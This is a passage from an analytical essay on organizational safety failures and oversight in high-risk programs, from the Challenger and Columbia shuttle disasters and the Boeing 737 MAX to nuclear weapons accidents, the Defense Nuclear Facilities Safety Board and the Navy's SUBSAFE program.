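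Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. The close calls are well documented, but supporters of high reliability theory can credit backups and alert officers for stopping them, while Perrow's supporters can credit luck. The Columbia board thought high reliability theory described the culture NASA needed, but it also took from Perrow the warning that extra layers of protection are not always the best choice.

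### Challenger

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. At ignition, pressure opened each joint slightly, and the rings had to spring outward to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber springs back more slowly. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had designed the joints so that hot gas would not reach the rings.

Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analyzed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and let the shuttle keep flying. Each time they found more damage, they accepted it because the previous flights had landed safely. In January 1985 a shuttle took off after three exceptionally cold nights. Hot gas got past the first ring in a joint and reached the second, leaving soot between them. That July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned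 the company's managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill a crew. Thiokol began work on a better joint, but NASA kept launching. Nobody gave priority to testing cold rings, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

On January 27, 1986, forecasts for Challenger's launch the next morning suggested that the O-rings would be at about 29°F, far below the previous minimum of 53°F. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the problem by telephone that evening. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F.

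They had trouble defending this limit because the people on the call were comparing only flights with damage. The January 1985 flight, at 53°F, had suffered badly, but so had a flight at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. The comparison left out all the flights without damage. The full record for the joints between the booster segments looks very different:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with O-ring damage |
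|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

Damage occurred on seven of 23 flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among those seven would be (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 1 in 250. The 65°F dividing line was chosen with hindsight, and no flight had tested the joints near 29°F. But the table shows that the 75°F flight was a poor reason to dismiss the engineers' concern.

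Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected to the new limit. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. Thiokol's managers in Utah then left the call to confer with their engineers. The engineers still opposed the launch, but only the managers voted. One of them told the vice president for engineering to put on a management hat. The managers rejoined the call and recommended launching. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Boisjoly later explained, "I had no data to quantify it." Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it.

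Challenger took off the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

### The Rogers Commission and Diane Vaughan

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, to investigate. It blamed poor communication and poor judgment by managers. The top officials who approved the launch had not heard about the argument on the telephone, and the commission thought they would almost certainly have stopped the launch if they had. It criticized NASA for making a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe. It also described a "silent" safety staff, a demanding launch schedule and a contractor that had reversed itself to please a major customer.

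Some social scientists attributed the Challenger disaster to groupthink, the tendency of close groups to suppress doubts. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* describes this as the leading theory until the sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996.

Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules to meet the schedule. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account of discovering that the controversial decisions had followed NASA's rules. For example, the Rogers Commission had treated NASA's waivers as reckless dismissals of safety requirements, but each waiver went through a formal procedure.

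Vaughan's explanation was the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. At first, damage to a ring violated the design. After engineers had analyzed and accepted it once, they treated similar damage as expected, and they could accept somewhat worse damage by slightly extending the same argument. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the last one, and nobody compared the latest damage with the original design. AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of the book, also notes that knowledge was scattered among groups that shared too little of it.

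Vaughan's account explains the five years before the accident better than the Commission's, because engineers and managers documented the damage and openly agreed to keep flying. The Commission's account fits the night before the launch better. No previous flight had made 29°F look normal, the engineers opposed the launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled them after their customer complained. Vaughan argued that even that night's discussion followed NASA's usual standards, under which an engineer without numbers had a weak case. She may be right that the participants were sincere, but they applied that standard only to the people who wanted to wait, even though the people who wanted to launch had no data for 29°F either.

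The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If a few managers misjudged the risk, NASA could replace them and improve its reporting lines, but if ordinary, rule-abiding work produced the decision, new managers could make the same mistake.

### Columbia

The shuttle's large external tank held supercold fuel under a layer of insulating foam. NASA originally required that the tank shed no debris that could endanger the crew, because parts of the heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. But debris hit Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles.

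The Columbia board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with images, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. NASA labeled the foam strikes "in-family," meaning it had seen and understood the problem before, and treated the tile repairs as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this strike a lower classification than earlier ones of its type and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's next flight.

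Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of foam struck the front edge of its left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. A case study by NASA (2011) reports that contractor engineers classified the strike as "out-of-family," a more serious category. Engineers at several NASA centers began to study it without waiting for orders.

Several engineers wanted military cameras to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit. The accident board counted three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now, a space news site. Program managers withdrew a request that had already reached the Defense Department and apologized because it had not gone through the proper channels. They told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures but did not explain how, and the engineers could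 not prove that the wing was damaged without the pictures.

The warnings became weaker as they moved up the hierarchy. The engineers' analysis was incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who summarized it for the mission's leaders left out the uncertainties. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, repeatedly said that foam was a maintenance matter. She was also due to manage preparations for the next launch, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. The safety staff did not correct this, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence.

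On February 1, superheated air entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth. The shuttle broke up over Texas, and its seven astronauts died.

Managers had assumed that nothing could have saved the crew. The board disagreed and described a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, that might have worked if NASA had started preparing early enough. In its findings on Spaceflight Now, the board also concluded that the information available during the flight was good enough to work out what the foam had done, even without better pictures, though such pictures might have persuaded managers.

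### The causes that returned

Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both investigations, noticed "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia disaster. In the second part of its report, *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Columbia board listed practices from 1986 that had returned: too little concern when the shuttle behaved unexpectedly, an ineffective safety program and schedule pressure. NASA had responded to the Rogers Commission by creating a central safety office, but had not given it direct authority over safety throughout the agency. Each space center kept its own safety staff, who depended on the programs they were supposed to check.

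The two disasters also differed in how the risks were discussed. The Challenger decision took one evening of formal discussion among 34 people, while loose groups of engineers across the country discussed Columbia's wing for days. The booster engineers had also written a series of increasingly worried memos, but the board found no such series about foam. The similar outcome suggests that the format of the discussion was not the main problem.

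The second accident is strong evidence that changing managers and organization charts was not enough. It is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory than it appears, because she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes. The board had its own documents and interviews, but its explanation of the similarities did not independently confirm hers.

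Schedule pressure returned. NASA had responded to the board by giving some engineers authority independent of program managers, but it also had to finish the International Space Station by 2010. Foam narrowly missed Discovery's wing in July 2005. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*, an article on Space.com, described the agency preparing to fly Discovery in 2006 before it had finished testing a redesigned tank.

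### What state control contributed

NASA's political sponsors helped create its schedule pressure. To win approval for the shuttle in 1972, NASA promised that it would be cheap enough to replace nearly all other American launchers. That required frequent flights, and the agency was still trying to increase them when Challenger was lost. Before Columbia, the government was losing patience with the space station's cost overruns, and NASA had promised to install a major section called Node 2 by February 2004. According to an essay on SpaceRef, a space news site, staff received a screen saver that counted down to that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the deadline encouraged managers to keep flying after the foam strike of October 2002.

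The shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia disaster, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover the space station's overruns. The agency cut its safety staff and transferred more of their work to a contractor. A private company might have raised prices or dropped a product, but NASA could do neither without political approval. Its leaders also chose to continue an ambitious program they could not afford.

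NASA was also the only customer for the shuttle's boosters, so if Thiokol had refused to support the launch and lost NASA's business, it could not have sold them to anyone else. Thiokol was a private company, but on this project it depended on the state as much as a weapons designer at Los Alamos did. This dependence made it harder for its managers to support their engineers, but it did not force them to give in.

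Government control does not fully explain the shuttle disasters. The Rogers Commission found no evidence of outside pressure on the decision to launch Challenger, despite rumors that the White House had wanted the shuttle in orbit before Reagan's State of the Union address, scheduled for that evening. The Navy's reactor program also depended on Congress and a single customer, yet by 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

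Public ownership also helped investigators. NASA set up the Columbia board within two hours of losing contact with the shuttle. The board published a detailed account in less than seven months and criticized the White House and Congress as well as NASA. The Soviet government, by contrast, took years to disclose the faults in Chernobyl's control rods. A state program can be investigated honestly only if the government allows findings that may embarrass it.

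### Boeing's 737 MAX

Commercial pressure can have similar effects. In 2011 Boeing decided to update its 737 airliner because airlines were rapidly ordering a more efficient model from Airbus, its European rival. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

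In a 2020 report, the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. That gave the company a strong reason to present the new plane as almost identical to the old one. Program managers put a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would respond within four seconds.

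On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

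Boeing had many customers and no annual budget from Congress, yet its managers also worked to a deadline and underestimated a known hazard. However, NASA's engineers had years of flight data on damaged O-rings and foam strikes, while Boeing put a flawed new system into service. The MAX therefore most resembles the shuttle in the months between the two MAX crashes, when Boeing and its regulator knew about the danger and temporarily accepted it.

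Boeing also faced a financial penalty that NASA could not. It lost orders and agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Even so, in 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and some staff still feared retaliation for reporting problems.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an outside regulator, although the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, 2019, after most other countries had done so. No outside agency had equivalent power over the shuttle, because NASA both managed the program and certified that each flight was ready.

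## Self-regulation and accidents in nuclear weapons work

NASA certified its own shuttles, but it flew them in public, and the people who investigated its two disasters could publish what they found. Nuclear weapons programs have worked with much less scrutiny. Critics of state control often argue from their record, along these lines:

1. The state decides what a weapons program must produce, and by when.
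2. The state also inspects the work, so no independent body can insist on safety when it conflicts with a deadline.
3. The state can classify its failures, so outsiders cannot press for repairs.
4. Known hazards therefore persist until somebody dies or the secret gets out.

Companies also set deadlines and inspect their own work, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, but only the state can classify information. The accident record most consistently supports the claim that self-inspection weakens safety. The effects of deadlines and secrecy varied considerably from one accident to another.

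### Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin

As at Oak Ridge, the danger was an accidental chain reaction. In a small piece of plutonium, most of the neutrons from splitting atoms escape through the surface. Surrounding the plutonium with a suitable material reflects some of them back. At the critical point, each splitting atom causes on average one more to split, and beyond that point the reaction grows by itself.

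Los Alamos needed to know how close a bomb core came to this point in different surroundings, both to design weapons and to store them safely. Physicists added material step by step and measured how many times over the assembly multiplied the neutrons from a small source. Truslow and Smith give the results for an experimental reactor that the laboratory loaded with plutonium rods in November 1946:

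| Plutonium rods | Neutron multiplication | One divided by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 19 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 22 | 23 | 0.04 |
| 23 | 49 | 0.02 |
| 24 | Chain reaction | 0 |

Going from 10 rods to 15 almost doubled the multiplication, but the 23rd rod alone more than doubled it. An experimenter can plot the last column, estimate where it will reach zero, and stop before that point. Anyone working by hand near that point has very little margin for error.

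On the evening of August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core, alone except for a guard. His counters showed that one more brick would be too many, and as he pulled the brick away, he dropped it onto the stack. He took the stack apart quickly, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died on September 15.

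Louis Slotin led the group that did these experiments. On May 21, 1946, he was showing colleagues how to lower a beryllium shell over the same core. He held the shell open with the blade of a screwdriver instead of using spacers that would have kept it from closing. The screwdriver slipped and the shell dropped into place. Slotin knocked it off at once, but he died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived.

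The experimenters knew the danger. Physicists called the experiments "tickling the dragon's tail," and colleagues recalled that Enrico Fermi had warned Slotin he would be dead within a year if he went on. But hand assembly was fast, needed little equipment and had produced the data for the bomb, and the experimenters trusted their own skill. Deadline pressure explains why they adopted the method but not why they kept it, since Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's accident and Slotin was giving a demonstration when his occurred.

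The laboratory treated the first fatal accident mainly as a mistake by a man working alone. It began requiring at least two people and audible neutron counters for such work. It also moved the experiments to a new site in Pajarito Canyon, which was operating by April 1946, but people still assembled cores by hand. The laboratory's own safety engineer lost his post in January 1946, when the Army merged the safety staffs. Truslow and Smith report that safety groups in some technical divisions then lost interest and began to fall apart. The laboratory did not restore the post until December.

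Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's postwar director, ordered staff to stop any practice known to be unsafe, "irrespective of its priority and importance to the Laboratory program." Truslow and Smith explain that a peacetime laboratory could not take chances with human life, and they describe the order as part of a growing emphasis on safety that failed to prevent Slotin's accident. The order covered only practices already considered unsafe, and Slotin himself was best placed to judge the one involved in his accident.

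According to Truslow and Smith, his death made clear that such accidents could happen even with the most senior staff in charge. The laboratory banned hand assembly and began to build a remotely operated test building about 1,250 feet (380 meters) from its control room, with earth banks between them. Radiation weakens with the square of distance, so someone that far away receives about 1/144,000 of the dose at one meter, even before the earth absorbs any. Senior managers now had to approve each experiment in detail, and named people had to be present.

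Secrecy played little part in the delay, because everyone with the power to stop the experiments knew about them. The laboratory had nobody outside the group whose job was to reject its experiments. After the second accident, the laboratory corrected itself without a regulator, partly because the experiments had stopped and other sites needed the results.

### Windscale and Mayak

In the fall of 1957, three plants that produced or shaped plutonium for bombs had serious accidents within 30 days. A fire broke out at Rocky Flats, near Denver, on September 11. On September 29 a waste tank exploded at the Mayak plant in the Soviet Urals, and on October 10 workers found a reactor on fire at Windscale, in northwest England.

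The Windscale reactors were large, air-cooled blocks of graphite that made plutonium for British bombs. Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that operators had to release from time to time by carefully heating the graphite. On October 8 they heated it a second time because the first attempt seemed to have stalled. Some fuel caught fire, but the temperature gauges were not in the hottest places, so the staff did not find out for two days. They put the fire out with water on October 11.

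Deadlines contributed to this accident. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could prevent one, and hoped that success would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. Engineers had trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans to get more plutonium out of the reactors. John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research center, had earlier insisted on filters at the top of the chimneys as a safety measure, although they were expensive and other engineers mocked them. The filters caught much of the radioactive material.

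Macmillan asked William Penney, who directed Britain's bomb design, to lead an inquiry into the 1957 Windscale fire. Penney belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority, which also ran Windscale, so the state was investigating itself. Even so, his team wrote a candid report that blamed the second heating of the reactor, poor instruments, the lack of a proper operating manual and unclear responsibilities. Macmillan published a shorter account that put more weight on errors of judgment by the staff, because he feared the full report would help opponents of nuclear cooperation in the US Congress. Britain and the United States signed a new cooperation agreement in 1958, and the government released Penney's report in January 1988.

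At Mayak, the cooling system failed on a tank of liquid waste from plutonium production, and nobody repaired it. The waste dried out, heated up and exploded with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. Most of the radioactive material fell near the plant, but about a tenth drifted northeast across a region where some 270,000 people lived.

| | Windscale | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Reactor fire | Explosion of a waste tank |
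| What local people learned | The government banned local milk within days and told farmers why | Officials moved about 10,000 people, most of them months later, without explaining the danger |
| What the public learned | A partial official account within a month | A local newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights |
| Full official account | 1988 | The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989 |

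The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the Mayak accident in a British magazine in 1976. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish, although the CIA had known about the accident for years. Silence about the accident suited governments that had nuclear waste of their own.

Both governments could classify whatever they liked, but the British government had to explain the milk ban to farmers, newspapers and Parliament, so it could hide only the less flattering details. Soviet officials faced no such questions. Their secrecy did the most damage at Mayak because families who had not been warned went on eating contaminated food for months.

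### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

In 1959, after the Windscale fire, Parliament created an inspectorate for Britain's nuclear power stations but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's own sites. The United States later made a similar exemption.

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It gave the US Atomic Energy Commission, which already ran the weapons program, the job of encouraging the new industry and the potentially conflicting job of licensing it and keeping it safe.

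The Commission's handling of its own accident estimates shows the conflict between promoting the nuclear industry and regulating it. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. In 1964 and 1965 its experts revised the study for the much larger reactors that companies were planning, and raised the estimate to as many as 45,000. The Commission did not publish the revision until 1973, when critics were pressing for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Both figures were worst cases, and the study did not estimate how likely such an accident was. But the figures contained no weapons secrets, and publishing them would mainly have harmed the industry.

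The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975. Reactor development and nuclear weapons went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. With a few exceptions, the weapons sites stayed outside the new regulator's authority. Power companies needed a license from an agency that could close their reactors, while the Energy Department ran its plutonium reactors and judged their safety itself.

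Supporters of the exemption from outside regulation argued that a civilian regulator should not see weapons secrets or be able to halt work the president considered vital. The argument about secrets is weak, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long licensed private plants that make fuel for Navy submarines. The argument about halting work is stronger, because a regulator that can close the only plant making a warhead part can change military policy, which few governments would accept lightly.

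### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, which private companies ran for the government, made plutonium cores for American nuclear weapons. After the plant's second large plutonium fire, in 1969, Edward Martell, a chemist who did not work there, found plutonium in the soil outside the fence. The Atomic Energy Commission and the company that ran the plant had told neighbors little about the earlier releases.

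For years the Energy Department held that federal hazardous waste law did not cover its weapons plants. A court rejected that position in 1984, in a case about a plant at Oak Ridge. By then Rockwell International was running Rocky Flats, and the department was paying it performance bonuses. In 1988 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency began investigating reports that Rocky Flats was burning and dumping waste illegally. On June 6, 1989, their agents got inside by arranging a meeting about a supposed threat from environmental activists, and then announced a search.

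Rockwell argued that it could not both meet the government's production orders and obey environmental law, because it had nowhere legal to send some of its waste. This argument shifted blame to the government, but it was also an accurate account of the conflict between schedule and safety. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Members of the grand jury wanted to charge individual company and Energy Department officials, but prosecutors refused.

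The raid also weakens the argument against state control, because the state is made up of separate agencies. Two other federal agencies policed the contractor when the Energy Department failed to. They depended on a law that applied to the plant, a court that had enforced it and people willing to give them information.

The late correction disrupted core production for years. Rocky Flats stopped making cores in 1989 and never resumed. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the United States did not make another certifiable core for the Navy's W88 warhead until 2003, when Los Alamos produced two.

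### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress had created an outside reviewer for the weapons sites nine months before the raid. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a set of Energy Department slides, traces the decision to growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public. The law describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the defense nuclear facilities. Congress left both roles with the Secretary and made the new board an adviser.

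The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is supposed to have five members, all experts in nuclear safety. It describes formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy as its main product. It cannot fine anyone, close a building or withdraw a license, so its power comes mainly from making officials answer in public. The Secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation, draw up a plan for carrying out those accepted and explain any final rejection to Congress. The Board can also require the department to report on a particular problem by a deadline.

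That power can be slow to take effect. The department took eight years to satisfy the Board's recommendation on safety culture at Hanford, where Walter Tamosaitis had lost his post after raising concerns.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) also needs three members to take formal action. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), the Board has not had its full five members since before the pandemic, and its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Thomas Summers left that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term ends in October 2027. Summers could not have stayed much longer, because Congress had barred most members from serving past the end of their terms (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*,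 2025). Presidents of both parties have left seats empty, and the Board also lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Biden.

The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the Board would lose its ability to issue recommendations by January unless it gained new members. Before leaving, Summers gave senior staff the power to set reporting requirements, according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication. The staff have continued to inspect. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, August 2026) described a June fire at the laboratory's plutonium plant. The fire was the plant's fourth preventable one since 2023 in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which staff handle plutonium. Most of the plant's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require. *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (ExchangeMonitor,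 2026) reported two near misses at the underground waste repository in New Mexico.

These findings show that the staff can still spot hazards, but the Board can no longer turn a finding into a recommendation that the Secretary must answer. The fires began while the Board still had a quorum, so the findings are not evidence that sites have become more dangerous since it shrank.

The Board's inspectors have also had trouble getting information. In the summer of 2026 the Board's chair told Congress that the department had refused to give it unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026). The law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The department argues that some of the material is outside the Board's jurisdiction, according to nuclear-news'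 *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigners' account that calls the argument false. The law's wording favors the Board, which gets to decide what it needs. But without a quorum the Board has little leverage beyond complaining to Congress.

The department loosened its own rules at about the same time. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and plants and canceled four others. The department said the change would hold contractors responsible for results rather than procedures. In a November letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate, arguing that the changes ended standardized reporting of incidents and injuries. If so, the department has removed some of the data that would show whether its new approach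 is safe. In New Mexico, a bipartisan legislative committee unanimously called the weaker rules and obstructed oversight an "urgent threat," according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

### The Los Alamos shutdown of 2004

Officials can also stop too much work. G. Peter Nanos, a retired vice admiral, became director of Los Alamos in January 2003, after a purchasing scandal. In early July 2004 staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On July 16 Nanos suspended nearly all work at the laboratory.

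Los Alamos managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and rated 341 as low risk, 25 as moderate and 18 as high. Almost all the low-risk work resumed by mid-August, but most high-risk work resumed between October and February, and the shutdown did not officially end until May 2005. Managers could exempt mission-critical work, and some hazardous explosive tests went ahead under special supervision. Bradbury had told staff to stop unsafe work however important it was, whereas Nanos let some dangerous work continue because of its importance while stopping a great deal of low-risk work.

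Nobody knows what the shutdown cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) estimated $370 million, which later accounts usually repeat. GAO found neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how staff spent their time. The laboratory's estimate left out many support costs, while NNSA's was an upper limit that counted a whole unit as closed until its last activity had resumed. A laboratory spokesman told Physics Today that the shutdown had cost nothing beyond normal operations, which is true only in the sense that the government was already paying the salaries.

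The Los Alamos shutdown, which was meant to improve safety, also delayed work at other sites. Sandia National Laboratories could not make 300 planned weapon components because they needed a part from Los Alamos. GAO reported that almost all programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, but that some warhead programs had done so by leaving less time to analyze test results.

The missing disks had never existed, as Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* and others later reported. Staff had only entered labels for them in the inventory. Nanos had already blamed the staff. He called the laboratory's scientists "cowboys and buttheads," according to Physics Today's *Nanos Leaves Los Alamos* (2005). *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004) reports that he told employees who thought the rules were silly to "please resign now and save me the trouble."

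Brad Holian, a physicist with 32 years at the laboratory, found that its injury rate since 2000 had been lower than at comparable Energy Department laboratories and even at DuPont, a chemical company with a strong safety record. Nanos also had some evidence, since reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had risen from 81 in fiscal 2002 to 98 in the year before the shutdown. Holian's figures are a poor test of Nanos's case, because injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains and are little help in estimating the chance of a rare plutonium accident.

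According to a letter in Physics Today, the laboratory's accident rate was 2.0 for January to June 2004 and 2.5 for January to September. If staff worked similar hours throughout, the rate for July to September, the first months of the shutdown, was (9 × 2.5 − 6 × 2.0) ÷ 3 = 3.5. Staff may have reported more injuries while managers were watching closely, but the shutdown did not produce an obvious improvement.

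Dozens of scientists signed a petition calling for Nanos to resign, most of them anonymously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Head of Troubled Los Alamos Lab Resigns*. Nanos had told staff in November that the laboratory was coming out of its crises stronger, but he announced his departure in May 2005.

Holian feared that the shutdown would drive out young scientists and hasten the retirement of people who could have trained them. In May 2005, Rankin's *Los Alamos scientists face future* reported that many staff might retire early. Both were forecasts, and a count of retirements would not have shown whether the shutdown caused them. The government was about to put the laboratory's contract out to bid, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *Next Los Alamos Lab Manager to Get Hefty Pay Hike* that the winner would have to replace the University of California's pension plan. Long-serving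 employees had a good reason to leave before that happened, whatever they thought of Nanos.

GAO found that the NNSA had a reasonable basis for reimbursing almost all the costs of the Los Alamos shutdown, partly because the contract allowed shutdowns over serious safety concerns. It did not judge whether the whole laboratory had needed to stop. Reviews during the shutdown identified 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait. The manager of the NNSA's local office told GAO that safety practices at Los Alamos were ten years behind those at other Energy Department sites.

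The same manager had earlier discussed a series of shutdowns with the laboratory, each limited to one facility, but they had not agreed on a plan. Shutting down individual facilities would probably have been better. Los Alamos had halted some work at its plutonium plant in 2003 after two employees were contaminated, and Livermore halted some work at its own plutonium plant in January 2005, both without closing the whole laboratory.

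At least three serious incidents followed the long and costly 2004 shutdown. In one, two workers inhaled acid fumes in June 2005, and one did not tell managers for seven weeks, despite a hospital stay. The shutdown had not persuaded this worker to report an injury, perhaps because the worker feared punishment or did not take the rules seriously.

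## Independent technical authority

Independent technical authority is held by an engineer outside a program's chain of command, who sets the program's technical requirements and can refuse to waive them. If the engineer refuses, the program manager can fix the problem or appeal to someone more senior, but cannot ignore the refusal. This is a stronger power than that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can tell the Energy Secretary that a plant is unsafe but cannot close it.

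| Role | What its holder can do | What the program manager can do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommend a change | Decline it and carry on |
| Auditor | Report that work broke the rules | Dispute the finding, and carry on unless someone else steps in |
| Dissent channel | Take an objection to a senior manager | Carry on if the senior manager agrees |
| Technical authority | Refuse approval | Comply or appeal, and wait |

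On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers could object, but the managers responsible for the contract could overrule them. The two government programs with the best records, both in the US Navy, did not let the people responsible for the schedule overrule engineers' objections.

### USS Thresher and SUBSAFE

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of American nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was responsible for the Navy's submarine safety requirements, gave Congress the Navy's best explanation of the sinking in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

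The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, about 420 of the 3,000 joints would have been substandard. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the pipes. The exact cause remains unknown, but the shipyard already had evidence of bad joints, and the schedule had limited how many it checked.

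The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. It issued certification rules that December, changed them 37 times over the next 11 years and collected them in a single manual in 1974.

SUBSAFE covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and lets it surface if water gets in. Other programs handle fire, weapons and reactors. For every part that serves this purpose, the Navy certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing. It requires "objective quality evidence," which is records that workers make and sign as they do the job, such as weld forms and pressure test results. Without these records the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done." Missing data therefore keeps a submarine from sailing, whereas at NASA in 1986 engineers who lacked data lost the argument for delay.

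Certification continues after delivery. Anyone who opens up a certified system must record the work, restore the system and sign for it. The Navy also runs certification audits, which sample the records and equipment of one submarine before its sea trials, and functional audits, which examine how organizations work, including private shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters.

Three offices share control of the U.S. Navy's submarine program. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. The technical authority's named experts set the standards, decide whether to accept any departure from them, and are personally accountable for their decisions. The safety office runs SUBSAFE, the submarine safety program, and does the audits. When a submarine is ready for certification, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official with the other two offices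 present, and both offices must agree. Any of the three can halt certification until the problem is resolved.

This separates the engineers from the program manager, but not from the Navy. All three offices belong to the same command, and for submarines leaving a major overhaul, the certifying official is also in charge of the safety office.

### The SUBSAFE record

Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

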